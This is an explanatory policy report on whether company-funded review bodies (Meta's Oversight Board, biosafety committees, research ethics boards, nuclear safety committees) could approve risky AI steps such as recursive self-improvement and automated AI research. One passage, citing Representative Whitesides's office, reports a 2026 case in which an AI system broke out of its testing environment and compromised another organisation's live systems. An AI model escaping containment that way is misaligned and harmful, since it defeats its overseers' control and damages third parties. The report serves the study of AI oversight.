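# Company-Funded Oversight Boards in Other Fields as Models for Approving Risky AI Development

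## The four review bodies and the AI decisions they might be a model for

A company-funded oversight board is a group of reviewers funded by the institution whose conduct they judge. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for such a board to rule on disputed posts. American universities pay for committees that review genetic engineering and others that review experiments on people, and nuclear power plant operators run their own safety committees. Such boards are relevant to AI policy because scientists and campaigners have proposed that AI systems should not improve themselves or build their successors unless humans approve. One candidate for giving that approval is a board that the developer would fund and whose consent it would need before taking specified risky steps.

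### Whose approval counts

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries agreed on a wording of the rule at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", and the ban includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists also asked governments to register large training runs and put the burden on developers to show that their systems would not cross the line. The statement does not specify who gives the approval.

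Similar wording appears in the Global Call for AI Red Lines (*Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025. One of the organisers' examples of a possible red line is a ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". They give more detail on enforcement, proposing that national regulators license advanced systems and that an international body verify compliance. The regulators could presumably also give the authorization, but the organisers do not say so.

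Read literally, the rule lets almost any human give approval. An engineer who presses a key to accept an agent's code change has given explicit approval. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. That check is sensible, but the engineer works for the developer and is deciding on a single repair, not on whether the research should go ahead at all.

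Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* would place the responsibility higher up, with the company's directors, who under Delaware law must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting on the risks most central to the business. The paper recommends that management's controls include human approval for sensitive actions. It concedes that no court has yet held that self-improving AI falls under the directors' duty. Even if one did, directors would still owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders.

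MeriTalk reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI, create a cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets safety rules. A narrower bipartisan bill would have a federal centre track how far AI systems conduct AI research on their own. The sponsors' summary in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes monitoring, requests for company data and standard tests, but no approval requirement.

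AI developers have also proposed limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, training or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026 for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One of their principles would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. The education technologist Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His complaint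 is strongest if the company demonstrating the safeguards also judges whether they are sufficient.

### The steps a board would rule on

Even with an approver in place, someone has to decide what needs approval. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause in development. The most likely candidates for approval are three decisions that developers already make internally.

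One such decision is whether to start a training run or let one continue. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good performance. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Since the condition applies to continuing a run as well as starting one, a board that adopted it would have to review the same run repeatedly.

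If a board approves runs model by model, a company refused consent for one model could move the computing power to another that the board was never asked about. A similar shift followed when OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August 2026, because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the affected kind of training fell by 59.2%, but the allotment to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, according to OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026).

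Another decision is whether to let AI agents run research on their own successor. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems, has no obvious starting date because people delegate this work in thousands of small, unremarkable steps. A board would have to pick a threshold, such as the point at which agents choose which experiments to run, or at which changes to training code take effect without a person reviewing them. The concern is that small errors and biases compound from one self-modification cycle to the next, as the Stanford author describes. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that if systems can fully build their own successors, the ways people secure, monitor and shape them become much more important.

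Another such decision is whether to use an unreleased model inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own tests and monitoring. Harm can occur well before release. Representative Whitesides's office cites a 2026 case in which an AI system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's live systems without any federal agency knowing in advance. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers of the largest models to periodically send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement does not give the state the power to refuse that use.

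### How much of the research agents already do

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its September post, it said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI reported. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex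 coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Anthropic uses a different measure and finds a steeper rise. By its index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that the company's recent improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no controlled experiment to support this judgment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

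OpenAI says its people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in August. Some human approval therefore already exists, but it comes from inside the company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not seem to think that is enough. In early September he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The volume of work limits what an outside board could add. In October OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. No committee could read all of that work, so a board would have to approve kinds of work, or the conditions under which agents do it, and leave individual tasks to the staff.

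### Where the four bodies came from

AI developers have set up their own safety boards, but these are new, and most have little public record. The four older bodies have been judging requests or complaints for years, some for half a century.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, created the Oversight Board after repeated public anger over how it handled posts. In 2016 it removed posts by Norwegian users, including the prime minister, that showed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then reversed its decision. In 2018 United Nations investigators criticised its slow response to the spread of hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. That November Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed an independent body to hear appeals. After a year of consultation, the company announced in December 2019 that a trust would oversee the board's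 money and administration. Harris described the trust on the company's behalf in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*. The first members joined in 2020. They are lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians from many countries. They hear appeals from users and cases that Meta refers, and decide whether the company was right to remove a post or leave it up.

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) grew out of scientists' worries about their own experiments. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments until the risks were clearer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA in 1976. NIH did much of the review itself at first,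 but its 1978 revision delegated most of that work to committees at the institutions where the research took place. An IBC reviews experiments with engineered genetic material, and at many institutions other biological hazards as well, and checks that the laboratory's containment is adequate. The guidelines require at least five members, including at least two with no tie to the institution apart from the committee. Most members are usually the institution's own scientists and safety staff. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies made an appeal somewhat like Berg's, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

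Research ethics boards, which US law calls institutional review boards (IRBs), became a legal requirement because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, and it kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure. The study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press exposed it. Federal health officials had already required committee review for research on their grants since 1966. Congress made this review a legal requirement in the National Research Act of 1974 for institutions that sought federal health funding for research on human subjects. The boards check that a study keeps risks to its subjects low and that people know enough to consent before they take part. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone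 with no other connection to the institution.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American reactors until 1975, required nuclear plants to have safety review committees as a condition of their operating licences. No scandal prompted the requirement, and an industry standard described the committees' duties. The first of the two tiers is the plant review committee, made up of plant staff, typically the heads of departments such as operations, maintenance and radiation protection. They review procedures, proposed changes and unusual events, and advise the plant manager. The second is the off-site safety review committee, which is outside the plant's line management and reports to the operator's senior executives. Its members are experienced engineers and managers, often including some outside consultants, and their duties include checking the plant committee's work. Federal rules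 let an operator make many changes to a plant without first asking the regulator, so these internal reviews matter more than their advisory status might suggest.

### What the four have in common, and some terms

The term "company-funded" only partly fits these four bodies. Meta is a company, and so are most nuclear operators, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs three nuclear plants, belongs to the federal government. Many biosafety committees are at universities. So are most of the about 2,300 research ethics boards in the United States, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. However, boards that do not belong to the institutions conducting or sponsoring the research increased their share of investigational drug research reviews from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Most of these are commercial boards, which charge sponsors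 or institutions for each review. In all four cases, the reviewed institution, meaning the company, university or plant operator whose conduct the board judges, pays for the review directly or indirectly.

Review boards funded by the institutions they review can have very different amounts of power. A board has prior approval power if an activity may not start until the board consents. Research ethics boards have this power, since a researcher may not enrol the first subject without their approval, whereas the Oversight Board mostly takes up posts that Meta has already dealt with. The reviewed institution must carry out a binding decision but may decline a recommendation. The timing of a review does not determine whether its outcome is binding, so a board might issue binding rulings only after the event, or see every plan in advance but only advise on it.

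A board also needs an outside enforcer, which is a regulator, funder or court that can punish the institution for ignoring or misleading the board. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine a plant operator, and NIH can suspend a university's grants. Without an outside enforcer, a board depends on the institution's word and on the embarrassment its members can cause by speaking up.

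The usual worry about paid reviewers is capture, a drift towards serving the interests of those they review. This can happen without bribery, because reviewers may want another term or contract, or may come to see problems as the people they review do. Capture is also hard to detect from the outside, because a high approval rate can mean either that the board is captured or that applicants have learned to send a strict board only careful proposals.

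## Which decisions reach the board and what it is told

Each of the four bodies sees only part of what its institution does, and the institution has some say over which part. Meta largely controls what its users may appeal. In laboratories and nuclear plants, the people who want to do the work usually decide first whether it needs review. How well a board can oversee the work depends largely on whether anyone else checks that first decision and how much the institution must tell the board about the cases it receives.

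### Appeals and referrals to the Oversight Board

Both the person who wrote a post and anyone who reported it to Meta may appeal to the Oversight Board, but they must first exhaust Meta's own appeals process. Meta then sends the user its final decision and, if the post is eligible for the board, a reference number needed to submit the case. Under the board's June 2025 bylaws, the user has 15 days to submit it.

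Users appealed about 524,000 cases to the board between October 2020 and June 2021, and by October 2021 it had taken on 20 (Oversight Board, 2021). A committee of members picks cases by criteria such as importance and value as precedent, and the board then asks Meta to confirm that the shortlisted cases are eligible. This check led Facebook, as the company was then called, to find that its original decision had been wrong in 38 shortlisted cases. It acted on 35 of them, and in the other three the user had already deleted the post.

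Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult, which the board can decline. In urgent cases Meta can ask for a ruling within 30 days, instead of the usual target of 90. Either way, the board rules after Meta has acted, and Meta decides what happens to the post while the members deliberate. The closest thing to advance review is a policy advisory opinion, which Meta can request before it settles a policy. Meta does not have to request one or follow its recommendations.

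The bylaws exclude many decisions from the board's review. Users cannot appeal decisions about messages, marketplace listings, fundraisers, Facebook's dating service or spam. Content on WhatsApp and Messenger is also ineligible, as are decisions about intellectual property and decisions Meta makes to meet a legal obligation. The board also cannot hear a case if the post is unlawful in a country connected with it and a ruling to allow the post could expose Meta to criminal liability or government action. Meta makes that assessment itself but must give the board its reasons.

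The board also could not review account bans until 2026. It could reverse the removal of a post but not the disabling of an account, although users with disabled accounts had been complaining to it since 2020. In the Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, a member writes that the board could not act until Meta invited it to take a pilot case. Meta chose the case, which concerned a widely followed Instagram account that had threatened a journalist and used slurs against politicians, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The board upheld the ban in June 2026. More than 750 members of the public had submitted comments, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*.

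Two thirds of the board's members must agree before Meta can change its own obligations under the bylaws in a way that removes an authority the board already has. But to amend the article on what users may submit, Meta must consult the board and get the consent of the managers who run the board's company, who may not unreasonably withhold it. The members cannot take up a new kind of case on their own initiative. An AI developer with the same control could let its board rule on public releases for years before letting it rule on a training run.

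### The tiers of the biosafety rules

A biosafety committee can stop an experiment before it starts, but only if that kind of experiment needs its approval. The current NIH guidelines, dated April 2024, divide work with engineered genetic material into six tiers.

| What the researcher plans | Who must agree, and when |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control | The NIH director and the committee, before the start and after a period for public comment |
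| Making genetic material that codes for extremely potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin | NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee, before the start |
| Transferring engineered genetic material into people | The committee, before the start, along with any other regulators concerned |
| Engineering disease-causing agents, and many experiments on whole animals and plants | The committee, before the start |
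| Lower-risk work, such as creating genetically altered rodents that need only basic containment | The committee, but the work may start as soon as the researcher notifies it |
| Exempt work, such as genetic material that is outside any cell or virus and that nobody has altered to enter one | Nobody, and the researcher need not register it |

Under the guidelines, the lead scientist first judges how much containment an experiment needs and whether it can start on notice alone. For work that needs approval in advance, the scientist submits a signed document describing the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the organisms that will carry them, any foreign protein they will produce and the planned containment. The committee then assesses the containment itself, so it can correct a scientist who has set the level too low.

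It cannot do the same for an experiment that it never hears about. If a scientist wrongly concludes that a project is exempt, the NIH guidelines do not require anyone else to look at it. Some universities close this gap by making scientists register exempt work too. The guidelines also treat a project as exempt if it fits both the exempt tier and one of the two tiers just above it, but not if it falls in any of the three most restricted tiers.

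If an experiment is not explicitly covered by any of the tiers in the guidelines, a committee may not authorise it until NIH has set the containment. This default would be useful in a rule for AI development, where new training methods appear faster than anyone can write categories for them.

An institution that receives any NIH support for research with engineered genetic material must follow the guidelines for all such research, including projects that a company or charity pays for. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of the agency's general terms for grants, repeats this condition. It doesn't cover companies that work entirely with private money, but NIH encourages them to comply voluntarily and offers to protect their trade secrets if they do. Some must comply anyway, because other funders, state regulations or local ordinances can impose the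 same rules, according to NIH's *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009). The leading AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so a rule tied to research grants would hardly affect them.

### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy, set out in its *Request for Comment* (2026), that would replace the guidelines and cover laboratory research on biohazards in general. It would add natural bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites that cause human disease; the present guidelines cover such organisms only if someone has engineered them. It would also add toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause some fatal brain diseases).

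The policy would also cover biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose, whereas the current one applies only to institutions that receive it for genetic engineering. Institutions with no NIH money would still not be covered, and NIH has asked the public how it might encourage them to comply.

The draft would replace the six tiers with three routes to approval. NIH and the committee would both have to approve the riskiest work, such as experiments on a new agent that has no official risk classification. The definition of a new agent mentions organisms designed with the help of AI. The full committee would decide on most other experiments, while a single member or a small group could approve a list of lower-risk ones. This would relax the current rules, which do not permit delegated review, according to a comparison table by NIH (2026). But no research covered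 by the policy could start on notice alone. Approvals would last at most three years, and a scientist would need new approval for any change that might affect the original safety assessment.

The draft would remove genetically modified plants, and plant diseases that do not affect people, from the rules. Its list of work that needs NIH's own approval omits the transfer of drug resistance, which today needs the NIH director's consent. Other people would check more of the scientist's judgements than they do now, but not all of them. The scientist would still make the initial risk assessment, and somebody would still have to decide whether a project poses a "known or potential risk to human health", since the policy applies only if it does.

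NIH has not finalised the policy. Its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for fall 2026, and NIH took comments until 19 October. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* lists the project in the third of four phases, in which the agency assesses comments and refines the text. The rules would take effect six months after publication, so even a final version issued in December 2026 would not apply before June 2027.

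### What counts as research on people

Whether a project goes to a research ethics board depends on two definitions in the federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Research is a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to knowledge that applies beyond the case at hand. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Changing someone's surroundings for research counts as an intervention, even if nothing physical is done to them.

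Under the Common Rule, a project needs review only if it is research and involves human subjects, and whether it counts as research depends on its purpose. A hospital that tries a new procedure on its patients to publish the results is doing research. If it tries the same procedure only to improve its own service, it may not be, though the patients face the same risk. The rule also explicitly excludes journalism, oral history and some public health surveillance.

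Research that does meet the definitions takes one of three routes:

- **Exempt.** The rule lists eight categories of mostly low-risk work, including many surveys and studies of ordinary teaching methods. Some need a limited check by a board member, usually of how the researchers will protect private data.
- **Expedited.** The chair or another experienced member can approve a study alone if it appears on a federal list and carries no more than minimal risk, meaning the sort of risk that people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. A single reviewer cannot reject a study. Only the full board can do that.
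- **Full board.** Everything else goes to a meeting at which a majority of the members are present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific.

The regulations do not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. Federal officials recommend that researchers not make this decision alone, because they have a conflict of interest, and many universities assign it to ethics office staff. In 2015 the government proposed an online tool that would have let researchers classify their own studies, but the final rule, published in 2017, did not include it.

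The Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, which apply regardless of who pays. If a company funds its own experiments on its customers and the FDA does not regulate the product, neither set of rules applies. A few states go further, such as Maryland, which extends the federal standards to all research on people within the state.

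### How a nuclear operator decides whether to ask

A nuclear operator's freedom to change its plant without asking comes from section 50.59 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.59. Every plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. The NRC reviews that report when it licenses the plant. Afterwards, the operator may change the equipment or procedures in the report, or run tests that the report does not describe, without the NRC's prior approval. It loses this freedom if the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence. It also has to apply for a licence amendment if the answer to any of these eight questions is yes:

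- Would an accident covered in the report become more than minimally more frequent?
- Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
- Would the consequences of an accident in the report become more than minimally worse?
- Would the consequences of a malfunction in safety equipment become more than minimally worse?
- Could the change cause a type of accident that the report does not consider?
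- Could safety equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not consider?
- Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel?
- Does the operator depart from the methods of calculation that the report used to establish that the plant was safe?

The operator's own engineers answer the eight questions. Under industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000, they first do a simpler screening, which asks whether the change could adversely affect a function that the safety report relies on. If they decide that it could not, as they do for many changes, they skip the eight questions. The operator keeps written records and sends the NRC a brief summary of the changes it has evaluated at least every two years. NRC inspectors examine a sample.

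One internal committee checks the engineers' work before a change is made, and the other checks it afterwards. Under the NRC's older model licence terms, the plant review committee reviewed proposed changes that affected nuclear safety and stated in writing whether each needed the regulator's approval. The off-site safety review committee read the evaluations of completed changes to verify that they had not needed that approval. Many operators have since moved these duties from their licences into their quality assurance programmes. The off-site committee can catch a pattern of wrong judgements, but it may review any single change too late to stop it.

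The NRC has thus left much to self-classification, in which the applicant judges whether its own activity falls under the review rules. This is reasonable because a large plant makes hundreds of changes a year, most of them trivial, and the people who know the equipment best work for the operator. A regulator that had to approve every new valve would have little time for the changes that matter. A board overseeing automated AI research would be in the same position. But when an applicant wrongly decides that a change needs no review, the change also skips the review that would have revealed the mistake.

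### The steam generators at San Onofre

In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators of the two reactors it ran at San Onofre, between Los Angeles and San Diego. In a steam generator, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The tubes are also a safety barrier, since a broken one can let radioactive water escape the reactor's closed circuit.

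Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built the replacements to fit the old spaces but changed the design. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were of a different alloy, and Mitsubishi had left out a central column that braced the old generators. An Edison vice-president had written to Mitsubishi in 2004 that the new generators would be similar to the old ones in many respects but would not be like-for-like replacements. Edison worked through the 50.59 process and still concluded that the new design did not need a licence amendment. It asked the NRC to approve only some related changes to the technical specifications.

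On 31 January 2012, a tube leaked in the Unit 3 reactor's new generators, which had run for less than a year. Operators shut the reactor down, and a small amount of radioactive gas escaped. Inspectors found that tubes had vibrated and worn against their neighbours, and eight of them failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow past the tubes, and the supports did not grip them firmly enough to stop them vibrating. Unit 2, already shut down for refuelling, also had unusual wear.

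Edison proposed restarting Unit 2 at 70% power. In May 2013 a panel of NRC administrative judges ruled that the agency's review of this plan amounted to a licence amendment proceeding, which would have let the public request a hearing. On 7 June, less than a month later, Edison announced that it would permanently close both reactors. The commission later vacated the panel's ruling because events had made it moot.

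The NRC's Inspector General then looked into how Edison had used the 50.59 process and how well the agency had overseen it. The October 2014 report found that NRC inspectors had examined Edison's paperwork in 2009 and missed an opportunity to identify weaknesses in it. This outside check was a sample inspection of documents, not a full review of the design.

A full review might not have saved the plant. The central error was in Mitsubishi's predictions of the steam flow, and the regulator's engineers could have accepted those predictions as Edison's did. Any internal committee that checked Edison's answers would have used the same numbers. The strongest evidence that the process did harm is in Mitsubishi's own analysis of the causes. Its design team had noticed that the mixture around the upper tubes would contain a high proportion of steam, and had considered changes to reduce that proportion.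 The team objected to those changes partly because they might make the design harder to justify under 50.59. Mitsubishi added that the changes might not have been enough to prevent the wear.

If that account is right, the test let a flawed design through without review and also gave the designers a reason to avoid changes that would have triggered one. A board that required AI developers to seek consent only above a certain amount of computing power or degree of autonomy could expect some developers to keep their projects just below the threshold. Some of those projects might be more dangerous than the versions that would have crossed it.

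### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether moods spread between people who never meet. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of emotional terms. For some users, Facebook then omitted some of their friends' positive posts, and for others, some of the negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted each time the user loaded the feed.

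The users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. The reverse happened with users who saw fewer negative posts. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word fewer per thousand according to Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who ran the experiment. Kramer and two co-authors who had worked on the study at Cornell University published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014. Many users were angry to learn that Facebook had tried to change their mood without telling them.

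The experiment seems to fit both legal definitions. The researchers designed it to produce general knowledge, and they changed what living people saw in order to measure the response. It still largely escaped ethics review because two institutions split the work. Facebook carried out the intervention, and the Common Rule did not apply to it because it was a private company using its own money. The rule did apply to Cornell, but Cornell's ethics board concluded that its professor had not been directly engaged in research on human subjects, since he had seen only results and no data on identifiable people. Cornell's part therefore needed no review, though the study would have needed one if Cornell had run it alone.

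The paper argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. *Forbes* soon reported that the policy had not mentioned research at the time of the experiment and that Facebook had added the word "research" four months later. In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern. Its editor accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company's data collection had not been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

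Some ethicists defended the study. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, argued that an ethics board could properly have approved it and even waived the usual consent, since the risk was small and companies adjust their feeds all the time. Even so, a board might have asked Facebook to exclude children or inform users afterwards, and nobody outside the company was in a position to make such requests. In October 2014 Facebook said that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the research, and it set up an internal panel for studies of particular groups or of deeply personal matters such as emotions. Facebook staffed the panel with its own employees and decided which studies they would see.

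AI developers could divide their work in a similar way, running a risky experiment themselves and giving a university or contractor only the results. If an approval board's jurisdiction covered only one institution, each participant could truthfully report that its own share did not need consent.

### What Facebook left out about cross-check

Even when a case reaches the board, the institution under review usually holds most of the facts. The Oversight Board's bylaws require Meta to give it the disputed post, basic information about the people involved, a history of the case and the reasons for Meta's decision. Members can ask for more if they reasonably require it, but Meta may refuse if it determines that they do not need the information, that supplying it is not technically feasible, or that lawyer–client privilege covers it. Meta may also refuse because of legal, privacy, safety or data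 protection concerns.

Facebook fully answered 130 of the 156 questions the board asked about decisions published up to the end of June 2021, partly answered 12, and declined 14. Several of the declined questions were about a user's earlier behaviour on the platform, which Facebook called irrelevant to the case. In the case over its suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Facebook declined to answer seven of 46 questions, including some about whether the platform's design had amplified his posts.

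When the company refuses to provide information, the members at least know that something is missing. The more serious failure involved cross-check, a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before Facebook removed them. When Facebook referred the Trump case, it asked the board for guidance on how to treat political leaders' accounts but did not mention cross-check, which the board believes covered many of those leaders. Cross-check came up only because members asked whether Trump's page or account had gone through ordinary moderation. Facebook told them that the system applied to a "small number of decisions". The board recommended that Facebook publicly explain how it chose accounts for cross-check, and judged that the company's reply provided no meaningful transparency.

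In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from leaked internal documents, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and that some of them could post material that would have got others suspended. The board then reviewed what Facebook had told it and concluded in October that the company had "not been fully forthcoming". It called the omission from the Trump referral unacceptable. Facebook conceded that it should not have used the phrase about a small number of decisions, and explained that the number had looked small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day.

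The board had asked a sensible question, but the answer did not reveal the scale of the system, and the board could not check it until somebody leaked the documents. The other three bodies are somewhat better able to check what they are told. At institutions with high-containment laboratories, the committee includes a biosafety officer who inspects the laboratories. An ethics board may send someone to observe a study, and off-site nuclear committees oversee audits of the plant. Inspection powers do not rule out concealment, though. The operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio misled the NRC about its inspections of a corroding reactor, and Texas A&M University failed to report a laboratory infection promptly.

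Facebook then did more than the bylaws required. It asked the board for a policy advisory opinion on cross-check and agreed to hand over the documents that the *Journal* had described. It also promised to supply the wider context of future cases, and the board said it would report on whether the company did so. The opinion, published in December 2022 after more than a year of work, found that Meta had structured cross-check more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which the company had claimed was its aim. Reviews took more than five days on average, and harmful posts could stay up in the meantime. The board made 32 recommendations, and in March 2023 Meta agreed to carry out 26 of them in full or in part. It rejected a proposal to publicly mark the accounts of certain protected users, so people who see a post still cannot tell whether its author is on the list.

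## Who pays for the review

The four bodies are funded in different ways, and each arrangement gives the payer a different way to press for the answer it wants. Meta puts lump sums into a trust. Drug companies pay commercial ethics boards for each review. Universities cover their own committees from general overhead, and nuclear operators count theirs as a cost of running a plant.

### How the money reaches the Oversight Board

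Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust in Delaware, and a professional trust company holds the money. The trust owns a limited liability company, which hires the board's staff and signs contracts with its members. Meta appoints a handful of individual trustees, who manage the limited liability company and can direct the trust company to release money to it. These trustees and the board's co-chairs approve the board's budget each year. Members' contracts fix their quarterly pay, so it does not depend on how they rule on posts.

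Meta cannot take back the money it has put into the Oversight Board's trust. Under the trust agreement, most recently amended in December 2025, the trust is irrevocable, and anyone who puts property into it gives up all interest in that property (Oversight Board, 2026). For tax reasons, Meta may swap the trust's assets for others of the same value, but the individual trustees decide whether the values match.

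Under the same agreement, nobody has to add to the trust, with one narrow exception. In the original version, Meta's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), the exception covered certain insurance costs during the start-up period. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws, Meta promised to pay for at least six years in advance. The individual trustees have to ask Meta for anything beyond that. Meta then decides how much to give, using the trust's annual reports to judge how effectively the board operates. The trust can still run out of money, even though the 2019 agreement made it perpetual as far as Delaware law allows.

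Meta also sees how the board spends its money. The 2019 agreement entitled Meta to monthly accounts for the trust and the limited liability company, normally by the third day of the following month, so that Meta could meet its own duties to financial regulators. The trustees had to keep the money in a single government money market fund unless Meta agreed otherwise. They still need Meta's consent for many investment decisions and for moving assets to another trust.

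### What Meta has paid

According to the Oversight Board, Meta contributed $130 million when it set up the board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in July 2022. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described the second sum as a three-year commitment.

Accounts of the next contribution differ. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026), citing a blog post by the board, reports a 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a single $30 million contribution that topped up the trust to fund the board through 2027. The two accounts are compatible if Meta added $30 million and the board could expect at least that much from the trust each year. In that case, the trust already held most of the money it needed. The board was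 cutting back at the time, and Social Media Today reported that lower funding would reduce its staff and its capacity to hear cases.

In early April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. Meta had also told members it might stop paying after 2028, and the board's staff expected another round of layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that the news came at the end of a year in which Meta had dismantled much of its moderation system and handed more of the work to AI and users.

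Eight weeks later, on 28 May, board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that new money would secure the board's operations through 2028. He called it a top-up and did not give the amount, which Reuters put at $13 million. Since the board already had funding through 2027, the $13 million seems to have bought one more year, at less than half the earlier annual figure. Savings from the previous cuts may have covered part of the difference. Altogether, Meta has committed either $323 million or $383 million since 2019, depending on which account of the 2024 contribution is right.

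These sums are tiny for Meta. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives the company's planned capital spending for 2026 as up to $145 billion. At that rate, Meta would spend $13 million in about 47 minutes and $30 million in less than two hours. It could easily afford a much larger board, but Platformer reported that Meta was looking for savings to help pay for its AI infrastructure. An AI developer's board would probably also cost tens of millions of dollars a year, money the developer could otherwise spend on computing power, which it most wants to buy.

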